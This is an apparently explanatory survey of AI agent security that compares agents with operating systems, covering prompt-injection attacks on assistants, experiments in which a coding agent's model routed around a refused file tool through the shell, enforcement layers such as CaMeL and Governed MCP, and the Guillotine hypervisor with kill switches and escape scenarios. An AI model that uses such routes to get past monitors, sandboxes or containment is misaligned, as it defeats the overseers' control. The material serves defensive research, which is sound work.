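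Two attacks worked on all four assistants. One obtained information that another user had given the assistant, because none of the assistants properly separated users' sessions. The other made the assistant send a message to an outsider, because nothing restricted whom it could contact.

The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The researchers then repeated them with other models on two of the assistants, IronClaw and OpenClaw. Six of IronClaw's seven weaknesses remained with GPT-5.5, but only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without changes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* concludes that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. The IronClaw results fit that conclusion better than the OpenClaw results, where a more cautious model evidently blocked some attacks that OpenClaw itself did not. But the researchers had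 not adapted the attacks to each model, and in one case a simple prompt injection overcame a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### 116 mechanisms from the textbooks

The May study excluded coding agents on the grounds that their tools and privileges were under tighter control. Li and colleagues studied these agents, using standard operating-system textbooks to list 116 mechanisms in 19 areas, such as files, networking and timekeeping. A textbook list also shows what agents lack, whereas a list drawn from research on agents would mostly contain things that agents have or that somebody has already attacked.

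For each mechanism, Li and colleagues looked for a counterpart in the documentation and code of five agent systems and in the research literature. They used Anderson's three requirements to decide whether a protection was really enforced. Each mechanism then got one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over | 11 | Works essentially as in an operating system | Reading a file |
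| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but relies on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path avoids | A file tool checks locations but the shell does not |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |
| Changed | 14 | Exists but behaves differently | Resuming a session restores its text but not its running programs |

These add up to 116. Li and colleagues also mark nine mechanisms as new, meaning they raise a problem that operating systems do not have. For instance, an agent that uses too many tokens wastes money as well as computing time. The total already includes these nine, because six also count as missing, two as changed and one as degraded.

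Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over, seven are ordinary functions and four are protections, all of which operate at the boundary between the agent and the machine it runs on. Inside the agent, Li and colleagues found no limits on the resources a task may use, no general way to undo a half-finished task, and no action log that the agent cannot alter. They consider the degraded mechanisms the most dangerous because they make the system appear protected.

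The count of 65 is only a rough measure of danger. It gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary, and it counts a few absences twice, such as missing crash reports. The machine's operating system also provides some of what the agent lacks, although it treats the whole agent as one user. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the verdict rests only on Li and colleagues' own analysis of the agents' documentation and design, not on testing.

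### Why a rule in the prompt is not a reference monitor

A developer who wants an agent to stay in one folder can write that rule in its standing instructions. Li and colleagues argue that such a rule meets none of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Nothing forces the model to follow the rule, so it is not always in force. It is not tamper-proof, because text from a file or web page reaches the model through the same input and may override it. It cannot be verified, because its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can fully analyse.

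The second failure is the most basic. An operating system keeps its table of entry points in memory that applications cannot change. A rule in the prompt has no such protection, because it reaches the model alongside the data it is supposed to govern, and better wording does not change this. Developers can make the rule harder to bypass by training the model to give standing instructions priority over later text. Li and colleagues give this training partial credit on the first requirement and none on the other two.

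Many products instead put the rule in code outside the model. Anthropic says that in its coding agent, Claude Code, instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries to do, but the program's permission rules determine which actions are allowed. If a rule forbids a tool entirely, the program removes that tool from the list given to the model.

This argument is about guarantees, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often models break rules in the prompt. A prompt rule that a model nearly always follows may be enough to prevent accidents, and it can cover things that permission rules cannot, such as not misleading a customer. But it is a poor defence against an attacker, or against an AI looking for a way around it. By contrast, Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, put checks between a model and the operating system, and the success rate of attacks fell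 from 98.3 percent to 7.7 percent.

### A check covers only its own path

Moving a check out of the model is necessary but not enough, because the check applies only to actions that pass through it. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They ran each agent in a fresh sandbox with no internet access. In some runs, a fixed script issued the tool requests in place of the model, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model GPT-6.1 Sol chose the actions.

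A lecture at UT Austin distinguishes two kinds of safeguard in coding agents. The first is a boundary on what the agent can access, which the operating system enforces. The second is an approval setting that determines when the agent must stop and ask a person. All three agents have a bypass mode that skips most approvals.

In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project's folder, but its shell allowed it. When the real model had to write a file there, it succeeded through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model was trying to complete its task, with no hostile aim, and the shell was the nearest way that wasn't blocked. Codex CLI's default mode avoids this problem because the machine's kernel enforces its sandbox, which covers the shell as well.

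Anthropic documents a similar limit in Claude Code. Its file rules cover the built-in file tools and the shell commands it recognizes, but not a separate program that opens files itself. Blocking every program's access to a file requires the operating system's sandbox, which users may not realize. The University of Vermont, in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, warns that Claude Code starts with no file restrictions configured. *AgentKernel* makes the more general point that today's harness checks are optional libraries that an agent framework can skip.

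Other experiments found weaknesses in the agents' records and controls:

- **Records:** In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite the transcript of their own session. When resuming a saved session, all three agents accepted a forged entry as a message from the user, because they did not check where it came from.
- **Stopping:** Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no stop command.
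- **Delegation:** An agent can start sub-agents to do part of its work. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the project's folder exactly when its parent could, so delegating a task never reduced the privileges behind it.

The failure to stop a task is especially important for safety, because the operator would have believed that the task had stopped.

The agents did better when a second model had to approve actions. Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure in the reviewing model, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection, and both agents they tested blocked the action every time. The reviewing model reads text that the agent controls, so the agent might be able to influence it, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

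The experiments covered 25 of the 116 mechanisms, and the results matched the analysis for 16 of them. Seven needed a more precise description, and two moved from missing to degraded because the agents had a weak version. If the 84 untested verdicts changed at the same rate, about half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. The untested verdicts may change at a different rate, though, because Li and colleagues favoured testing mechanisms whose verdict they could not settle from the documentation.

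The number of runs was also small. Five successes in five runs are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 57 percent. The results also apply to particular versions of products that change quickly. Li and colleagues tested version 2.1.289 of Claude Code, and the documentation already lists permission checks added in 2.1.290 and 2.1.292. Default settings change too. Starting with version 2.1.283, Anthropic made review by a second model the usual starting mode for interactive sessions.

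Neither study tested whether a model would try to get past a boundary for reasons of its own. In the tests of personal assistants, people supplied the hostile requests. The coding agents had harmless tasks, and the model's behaviour often made up for a missing check. For example, most of the agents' tools would overwrite a file someone else had just changed, but in all 99 valid runs the real model preserved the other person's edit, usually by rereading the file first.

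Good behaviour of this kind can make a boundary look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues found that the shells of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude Code could all reach a computer on an internal network. Asked to fetch a page from that computer, the real model did so in five of five runs in Codex CLI and one of five in Gemini CLI, but never tried in Claude Code. The model was the same each time, so the difference probably came from the instructions and tools each harness gave it. Someone watching only Claude Code would have seen no violations, even though its shell could reach the same computer.

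## Designs that place an enforcing layer beneath software agents

Researchers have proposed several layers to supply the protections that current agents lack, and three show the main approaches. *AgentKernel* surrounds everything an agent reads, remembers and does. *Governed MCP* checks each tool request inside an operating system's kernel. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written.

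Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's email and send the summary to Dana, a colleague. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the company's price list to an outside address. A sandbox would not prevent this, because it has to permit email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected instruction can then leak sensitive data in a plausible message.

| | AgentKernel | Governed MCP | CaMeL |
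|---|---|---|---|
| What must work correctly | Identity registry, the layer itself, the machine's kernel, two judging models | Kernel, agent's sandbox, one judging model | Planning model, program that runs the plan |
| What the layer checks | Incoming text, memory and actions | Tool requests | Tool requests and the origin of their inputs |
| When | Before the model reads, when it stores or retrieves a memory, and before, during and after an action | Before each request runs | Before each request runs |
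| Policy | Whatever the developer, the operator and the current context all permit | Fixed rules and a model's judgement of danger | The plan, plus rules about where data came from and who may read it |

### AgentKernel: checks from input to action

*AgentKernel* treats the agent as untrusted, including its language model. The agent can reach the model, its tools and its stored memory only through three connecting programs that the layer controls. The layer has four parts, and the email task would pass through them in this order:

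1. **Identity.** Before the assistant starts work, a registry signs a certificate that ties it to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. The certificate also sets an upper limit on its permissions. The layer keeps the secret key that proves this identity, so the assistant cannot copy it.
2. **Incoming text.** The layer labels the email as coming from outside. A fast filter looks for known attack phrases, a small language model judges whether the text tries to manipulate the assistant, and another check looks for manipulation spread over several messages. If the hidden instruction gets past all of these, the assistant's model reads it.
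3. **Memory.** If the assistant saves a note about the email, the note carries a label saying that it came from an untrusted source. Later sessions can then treat it as information and not as an instruction.
4. **Actions.** When the assistant asks to send a message, fixed rules compare the request with its permissions. In unclear or high-stakes cases, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and may ask a person to confirm it. The layer then gives the machine's kernel a list of the files and network addresses that the mail program may use. Afterwards, it compares a record of what happened with the agent's plan. This would show, for example, that the assistant had claimed to send a summary but never did.

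The assistant's permissions are those that the developer, the operator and the current context all allow:

$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}.$$

If the developer allows the assistant to email anyone and the company restricts it to staff, the assistant can email Dana but not the outside address, even if the model follows the hidden instruction completely. If nobody has limited the recipients, whether the outside email is blocked depends on the language model that judges intent. The kernel's list of network addresses would not help, because both emails leave through the same mail server.

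*AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a way to give the enforcing layer more information about an agent's actions. The kernel passes relevant system calls to a separate program before carrying them out, and a proxy decrypts web traffic so that a language model can assess a request's contents. For other connections, which would include a direct connection to a mail server, the model receives only the destination.

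*AgentKernel* labels each note in an agent's memory separately, according to the passages that support it. The safest rule would give every note from a session the label of the session's least trustworthy source, but a single web page could then make all of the notes suspect. Separate labels keep more of the memory usable, but an attacker who makes the passages hard to tell apart could cause the layer to mark an untrustworthy note as trusted.

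*AgentKernel* reports no measurements of safety, usefulness or speed, and describes such tests as pending. It makes the plausible but untested claim that a firm boundary would make agents more useful, because operators could safely give them more tools.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested a simpler design that relies on permissions alone. The agents ran on a small kernel with machine-checked proofs, which refused any call to a function that the agent's task did not need. The tests came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent's tools return. The restriction cut the attack success rate from 48 percent to 7 percent. Without attacks, agents completed 58 percent of tasks with the restriction and 68 percent without it, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only 37 tasks.

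Every attack that still succeeded used functions the task required. About half sent money to the attacker with the function the agent needed to pay a bill. Permission to send email has the same weakness unless it limits the recipients.

### Governed MCP: a check inside the kernel

*Governed MCP* puts the check in the kernel, out of the agent's reach, rather than in a library that the agent can skip. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools.

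When the assistant asks to send a message, the kernel first checks that the request has the right form, that the assistant's trust level allows it to use the email tool, and that it is not making requests too fast. The kernel then searches the request for known attack phrases, uses a language model to assess whether the action is dangerous, and applies twelve fixed rules. If the language model is unavailable, the kernel refuses every request.

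The kernel compares the judging model's scores for the words "Dangerous" and "Safe", which takes a single pass through the model and no written answer. If the model's confidence in "Dangerous" is above 90 percent, the kernel refuses the request. Between 70 and 90 percent, the kernel allows the request but logs a warning.

The summary for Dana would probably pass. The message with the price list might pass too, because the model judges the requested action without comparing it with what the user asked for. The system also does not yet check what tools return, so nothing would filter the hidden instruction before the assistant read it.

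In a test on 101 requests that the system's author had written and labelled, the kernel blocked 30 of the 37 dangerous ones and 9 of the 64 harmless ones. With the judging model switched off, it blocked only 10 of the 37. Most of the protection therefore came from a neural network, which nobody can verify in the way Anderson required. The system did better on another set of 260 actions, where it missed 7 of the 176 unsafe ones and raised no false alarms.

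The judging model also causes nearly all of the delay. The other checks together take about 11 millionths of a second, while the model takes about a third of a second on short prompts, which limits the whole machine to roughly three checks per second. With longer prompts on the experimental operating system itself, each judgement took 2.6 seconds.

### CaMeL: a plan that the email cannot change

CaMeL does not try to detect hostile text. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, it uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan. The email task would go as follows:

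1. The planning model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has it summarised and sends the result to Dana.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and passes it to the second model, which has no access to tools. This model writes the summary. The planning model sees neither the email nor the summary.
3. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
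4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that examines the recipient, the text and their tags and then allows or refuses the action.

The hidden instruction cannot make the assistant send the price list, because the plan contains no such step and the model that reads the instruction has no tools. But the email can still influence the summary, for instance by leading the second model to write that the supplier has a new bank account. Dana would then receive this false statement from a colleague's assistant.

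The tags stop some attacks of this kind. If the user had asked the assistant to write to whoever the email named, the address would carry an untrusted tag, and a policy could block the message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL blocks. A policy can also stop the assistant from sending private text to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

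A false summary is harder to stop. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the subject and body of a message must come from trusted sources. That rule would block the false bank details but also every accurate summary of the supplier's email, because any summary inherits the email's untrusted tag.

### When several agents share the work

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five language models and 949 attack cases for each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when every agent ran it.

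The remaining attacks all succeeded because an agent had put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then read the text as part of a legitimate request. In the email task, this could happen if one agent wrote the summary and pasted it into a request for a second agent to send it. Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and data through separate channels and made the interpreter enforce the separation, after which no attack succeeded.

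Alhindi found a similar problem in a team of five agents that paid invoices. No single agent could read untrusted text, see private data and take consequential actions, but together the agents could do all three. A hidden note in an email reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of them that agent changed a supplier's bank details.

Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a simple program that extracted only a few fields, such as the invoice number and the total. In another 40 runs, the note never reached any agent. This would not work for Dana's summary, because a model has to read the whole email to summarise it.

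### What enforcement costs

The most direct drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success rates by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separate channels for instructions and data lowered success rates by another 3.2 points on average.

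One reason is that the planning model must write a program to handle data it has not seen. A request to "deal with this email" is especially hard to plan for, because the right steps depend on the email's contents. The loss in performance varies with the task, however. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent on AgentDojo, where a single agent does each task.

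*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, and noted that CaMeL's programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests.

CaMeL can also waste work because it applies a policy only when the plan reaches the relevant action. A plan that lacks a required approval may run for a long time before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this waste by checking the whole plan before it starts and telling the planning model what to repair. Their method can also enforce rules that require something to happen eventually, such as closing every support ticket the agent opens. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

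Designers can avoid some refusals by asking a person to decide, but people who receive many routine permission prompts tend to approve them without reading. Suppose Governed MCP asked for permission where it now refuses, and one request in 1,000 was dangerous. At the error rates from the 101-request test, 10,000 requests would lead to about 1,413 prompts, 8 of them for dangerous actions. Someone who had approved hundreds of harmless requests could easily approve those 8 too. Ordinary work might cause fewer false alarms than the test did, but dangerous requests might also be rarer.

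Tracking where data came from could let an assistant prompt the user less often. It would not need to ask about Dana's address if the user had supplied it, but could ask about an address that came from the email.

Finally, someone has to write the policies. A company would have to decide in advance who may read the supplier's emails, which outsiders its assistants may contact, and when to make exceptions. *AgentKernel* assumes correct policies and leaves open who should write them. Combining permissions by intersection limits the harm from one careless grant, but it also lets one overly strict party block a legitimate task.

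The published tests mostly avoid this difficulty. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies because any choice would have been arbitrary, so their results measure the effect of the fixed plan, not of the tags. Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's solution, and acknowledges that someone setting permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more.

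### Whether better models could replace the layer

*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) discusses the view that these drawbacks might be unnecessary if models learned to recognise and ignore hostile instructions. The paper proposes ArbiterOS, a design in which a fixed program takes control after every step and decides whether the next one may run. For instance, the program could require a check of Dana's summary before the assistant could use the email tool.

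Xu and colleagues argue that a better model only makes good behaviour more likely, but some rules must hold whatever the model does. Their examples include a spending limit of $5, a fixed response when an outside service fails, and a record that proves to a regulator that a check took place. They compare a model that enforces its own rules to a lawyer who drafts a contract and is then the only judge of disputes about it.

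Some evidence supports the opposing view. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of cases against GPT-4.1 but only 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent for that model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. No successes in 949 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent, and attackers who adapt to a model may do better than a fixed benchmark. They cite a large study in which such attackers had some success against every leading model tested. A low rate also doesn't always indicate capability. Only 2.1 percent of attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest of the five models, perhaps because it often failed at whatever it attempted.

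The case for a separate layer is strongest for rules that a simple program can apply, such as a spending limit, and weaker for judgments such as whether a summary is faithful. ArbiterOS can guarantee that a summary is checked, but a language model would have to check it. The model's verdict would be no more certain than other model outputs, and it would improve with better models.

### Misled agents and agents with their own aims

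Most of these designs are meant to stop outsiders from misleading an agent, not to constrain an agent with harmful aims of its own. CaMeL offers the least protection against such an agent because it trusts the planning model. Outsiders cannot easily mislead that model, since it never reads their text, but a fixed plan does not help if the model that writes it has harmful aims. In Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, any value that the planning model writes directly into the program counts as trusted. A rule that recipients must be trusted would therefore not stop the model from choosing the wrong recipient for an email, though a rule about who may read the email still could.

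*AgentKernel* and *Governed MCP* both treat the agent as a possible attacker, so they are more relevant here. But they rely on language models to judge difficult cases, and an agent can keep trying. Governed MCP missed 7 of 37 dangerous requests. If misses were independent, an agent that made ten different dangerous requests would have about an 88 percent chance of getting at least one through. The refusals might alert operators first, unless the agent could predict which requests the model would refuse.

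Alhindi came closest to testing a hostile agent, by replacing the language model with a script that made every call an attack needed. The kernel blocked 73 percent of these attacks, and the rest used only functions that the task required. The same permissions would probably restrain a capable agent less, because it could search the functions it was allowed to use for the most useful harmful plan, while the script had fixed goals.

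Such an agent might also find flaws in the layer. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the proxy that was supposed to be the only way out.

In the email task, an assistant with its own aims could, without breaking any rule, send Dana a slanted summary that led her to make a bad decision. The user asked for a summary, Dana is the right recipient, and the message contains nothing she isn't allowed to read. The designs could catch this only if a judging model compared the summary with the email and detected the slant. *AgentKernel* classifies a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability problem, not a security violation.

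## Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for dangerous AI models

An agent with its own aims could also attack the code of the layer that constrains it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a machine meant to hold a hostile model that is very good at such attacks, even if the model studies its container in order to escape.

Guillotine is a proposed hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating system that divides a machine into isolated virtual machines. Cloud companies use hypervisors to run different customers' software on one computer. Guillotine would contain a model after training, while people use it. Mickens and colleagues want it to supplement training for good behaviour, much as Yudkowsky wants isolation as a fallback. In *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes the basic idea as supplying the technical enforcement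 that many AI safety policies lack.

### Why an ordinary hypervisor is not enough

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and the software in its virtual machines take turns on the same processor cores. Privilege modes stop a virtual machine from reading the hypervisor's memory, but the two still share parts of each core, such as caches, which store recently used data for fast access. What the hypervisor leaves in these parts affects how fast other programs run, so a program may be able to infer something about the hypervisor by timing itself. Security researchers call this a side channel.

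Cloud companies worry mainly that one customer will learn another's secrets this way, while Mickens and colleagues worry that a model will learn how its container works and use that knowledge to escape.

Ordinary virtual machines also give a program a lot of code to attack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a conclusion, drawn from a test with the model GPT 5.6-Cyber, that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

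### Separate cores and a small hypervisor

Guillotine has two kinds of processor core. Model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor. Each kind has its own memory and caches, and no wire connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time, read and change its memory, wipe its caches or cut its power.

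Suppose the model needs a record from a database:

1. The model core writes a request in a small region of memory that both kinds of core can reach, and signals a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request. The model can use only devices for which the hypervisor has granted it a port, which is a permission to use one particular device.
3. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor core contacts the database itself. It can log the exchange for later inspection.
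4. It puts the answer in the shared region and signals the model core.

This resembles a system call, except that the checking code runs on a different core from the program it checks. The hardware also limits how often the model can signal the hypervisor, so that a flood of requests cannot overwhelm it. The model must also go through ports to reach the graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of its calculations.

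The hypervisor cores also stop the model from adding or changing machine code after it has loaded, which is meant to prevent it from rewriting itself to become more intelligent. A language model can still improve its results by writing itself notes and plans, because these are data, not code.

The hypervisor's software can be small because the hardware provides much of the separation. The software does not have to share a core among several virtual machines or imitate devices for them. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove it correct, as researchers have done for a few small kernels. If the software fails one of its own checks while running, it shuts down the whole system.

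The hardware and the software each partly make up for failures in the other. If the hardware leaks information about the software, the model should still find no flaws to exploit. If the software does have a flaw, the model can reach it only through requests, and an attacker could not simply add new code, because the hypervisor cores lock their own code too. But a model that did take control of the hypervisor's software would gain that software's control over the rest of the machine, leaving only the defences outside the machine.

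### The network

A Guillotine hypervisor encrypts its network connections and identifies itself with a certificate signed by an AI regulator. The computer at the other end can detect that it may be communicating with a dangerous model and handle its messages more cautiously. This gives outsiders some protection if the hypervisor lets a harmful request through.

Guillotine systems also refuse connections from each other, to stop several models from working together to improve themselves. The refusal covers only direct connections.

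### Kill switches and votes

The last technical defence is physical, and borrows from nuclear power plants, aircraft and rockets. Administrators use a control console with its own wires to the hypervisor cores, which the model cores cannot reach. The console can put the system into any of six states:

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks |
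| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or logs more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The switches damage the cables, so staff must replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

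The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular signals called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline, so a model cannot escape control by breaking the link.

Guillotine has seven administrators. Any three can impose a stricter state, but relaxing one takes five. A model that tried to talk its way out would therefore have to win over five people. It would also need five to block a shutdown, because if it had only four, the other three could still order one. If each administrator independently had a 20 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least five did so would be

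$$\sum_{k=5}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{7-k} \approx 0.5\%.$$

If each had a 50 percent chance, the result would be about 23 percent. The true risk is probably higher than such figures, because an argument that persuades one administrator may well persuade the others. As Mickens and colleagues describe the voting rule, it would also let three mistaken or deceived administrators have the data centre destroyed.

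The switches could stop a model that controlled every program on the machine, but only if somebody noticed its misbehaviour. The detector for this is part of the hypervisor's software, so a model that took over this software might be able to suppress the alarm while the heartbeats continued. Destroying the machine would also not affect any copy of the model that was already elsewhere.

### The 2016 survey of containment

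*The AGI Containment Problem*, by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, had already described what a container for a powerful AI should do. Its main example is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have used bugs in such games to run their own code inside them. An AI that did the same could set its score to the largest number the game can store. It might then find a flaw in the software around the game that allowed an even higher score. By that point it would be running its own code on a server, although its only goal was to score well in the game.

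This makes testing awkward, since developers learn what an AI is capable of by testing it, and the tests may themselves be dangerous. The survey listed six requirements for a container. Guillotine meets some of them better than others:

| Requirement | In Guillotine |
|---|---|
| Block unintended inputs and outputs | Separate cores and memory, with every device behind a port |
| Keep logs and debugging data accurate | Hypervisor cores read the model's memory directly |
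| Provide tripwires, which are checks that stop an AI if it behaves abnormally | Alerts on chosen code or memory, and the misbehaviour detector |
| Make every run repeatable, so that people can study faults | Detailed logs, but no promise of identical reruns |
| Restore the hardware to a clean state after a test | Hypervisor cores can wipe a model core, but the design does not describe a full reset |
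| Keep separate experiments from communicating | Guillotine systems refuse each other's connections |

In 2016, no available software met all six requirements. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought developers could largely meet them by layering existing methods, so that an AI that broke through one layer would face another and might set off an alarm. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposed a rule for using the results of such tests: a claim that a system is safe to deploy can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on.

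### What researchers have built

Guillotine is a design from a workshop paper, with no prototype or measurements. Other researchers have since built systems that resemble parts of it.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the hardware isolates from each other and from the rest of the computer. The agent can reach files and the network only through the supervisor's machine, so the rules should hold even if the agent takes over its own operating system. On 12 kinds of office and research task, Airlock raised the average completion time from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or about 7 percent. Adding a log in an outside ledger raised it to 95 seconds. Even if the agent broke into the supervisor, it could not alter the log's past entries unnoticed.

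Those figures come from a development board that imitates processors not yet on sale. The language model ran on OpenAI's servers, so Airlock contained only the harness and tools. Airlock does not rule out all covert channels through shared hardware, which are the reason Guillotine uses separate cores. It also does not cover misuse of services the agent is allowed to use.

Guillotine requires hardware that can prove to a third party which software it is running, a process called attestation. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, show that something similar is possible with existing Intel and Nvidia chips. KNOX checks each of an agent's actions and produces a signed record that several regulators can verify independently, without seeing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Producing this evidence adds less than 1 percent to the running time. KNOX addresses the threat of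 an outsider misleading the agent, not that of a hostile model.

### When the application can find flaws in the kernel

The analogy with operating systems relies on the seldom-stated assumption that most programs never look for flaws in the kernel. Kernels have many flaws, but under this assumption an operating system can be useful for years while its makers repair them as people report them. That approach may no longer work if the application is very good at finding flaws.

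Anthropic (2026) reported in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models to 680 open-source projects, which had patched at least 629 of them, according to the company's public dashboard. Defenders can move faster on their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

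Only about one in eight of the flaws reported to open-source projects had a known patch, so for now AI finds flaws in such software much faster than people repair them. This is a serious problem for a container made from ordinary system software. A small layer that one company controls has better prospects, because the company can have its best models attack the layer and then fix the flaws they find before it puts anything dangerous inside. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this kind of testing. But the model inside may be more capable than the models that tested the layer, and might find flaws they missed.

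Guillotine aims to limit the weaknesses a model can find by keeping the software small, proving it correct and hiding its workings. The general design can hardly be kept secret, since the paper is public and future models may train on it, but the separate cores can still hide what the hypervisor is doing at a given moment.

### Isolation against usefulness

*The AGI Containment Problem* sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or its development. Heavy containment severely limits what the AI can do, for example by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. According to the paper, light measures were enough for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for an AI that could improve itself.

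Mickens and colleagues preserve most of the model's usefulness by isolating it only partly. In the standard state, it can receive any input and send any output that the checks allow. Safety therefore depends on the hypervisor identifying unreasonable requests and the detector identifying misbehaviour. The paper does not settle on a design for the detector.

Guillotine might also be slow. *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads*, from Edera, which sells hypervisors, objects that passing all GPU traffic through hypervisor cores could create a serious bottleneck, and that the Guillotine paper does not address this. Airlock's 7 percent figure is little help in estimating the slowdown, because none of Airlock's GPU traffic went through the supervisor.

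Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, note that an agent needs broad privileges to be useful but could misuse them. They consider shutting down a whole chip too disruptive when operators only suspect a problem. They propose that the hardware slow the suspect model down, which gives people time to investigate. In simulations, cutting a single resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent. Throttling could fit between Guillotine's standard and severed states.

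OpenAI's recent experience gives some idea of the drawbacks of stricter isolation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models that escaped the company's test environment in July 2026 hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Guillotine's threat model would not strictly cover this case, since it assumes a model already in use. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that in October the company said it would no longer let its frontier models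 use the internet during training. Developers can simulate the outside world for a model in training, but an assistant that books flights needs access to real booking systems.

### Outputs that reach people

Edera also points out that a model does not need to escape if it can influence people through convincing emails or documents. *The AGI Containment Problem* made the same point with informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and persuaded people playing its guards to let him out, although they had a financial reason to refuse. Other players later got the same result. The survey concluded that an untrusted AI above some level of intelligence should not hold unrestricted conversations with people, and that at a still higher level even its log files need careful handling.

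Mickens and colleagues propose a hypervisor that can filter or rewrite whatever the model sends. No single administrator could release the model. The hardware would show signs of tampering if the model persuaded a technician to alter it, and inspectors would also check for new equipment installed at the model's request.

These measures protect the container and the people who run it. They do much less to protect a user who follows the model's bad advice, because a filter can remove only the advice it identifies as bad. Mickens and colleagues accept that the best way to detect misbehaviour depends on the model and on what it interacts with. Edera argues that this undermines the aim of a general container, since each new kind of model might need a new detector. The objection is fair about the detector, but the separate cores and the kill switches would work for any model.

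### Who would have to use it

Guillotine cannot protect against a model that runs on ordinary hardware, so Mickens and colleagues add a legal level that would require potentially dangerous models to run on Guillotine systems. Regulators could check compliance remotely through attestation and send inspectors to examine the hardware and kill switches, similar to inspections under nuclear arms treaties. To offset the extra cost, the law could offer a safe harbour, which would reduce a company's liability for harm caused by its model if the company had followed the rules.

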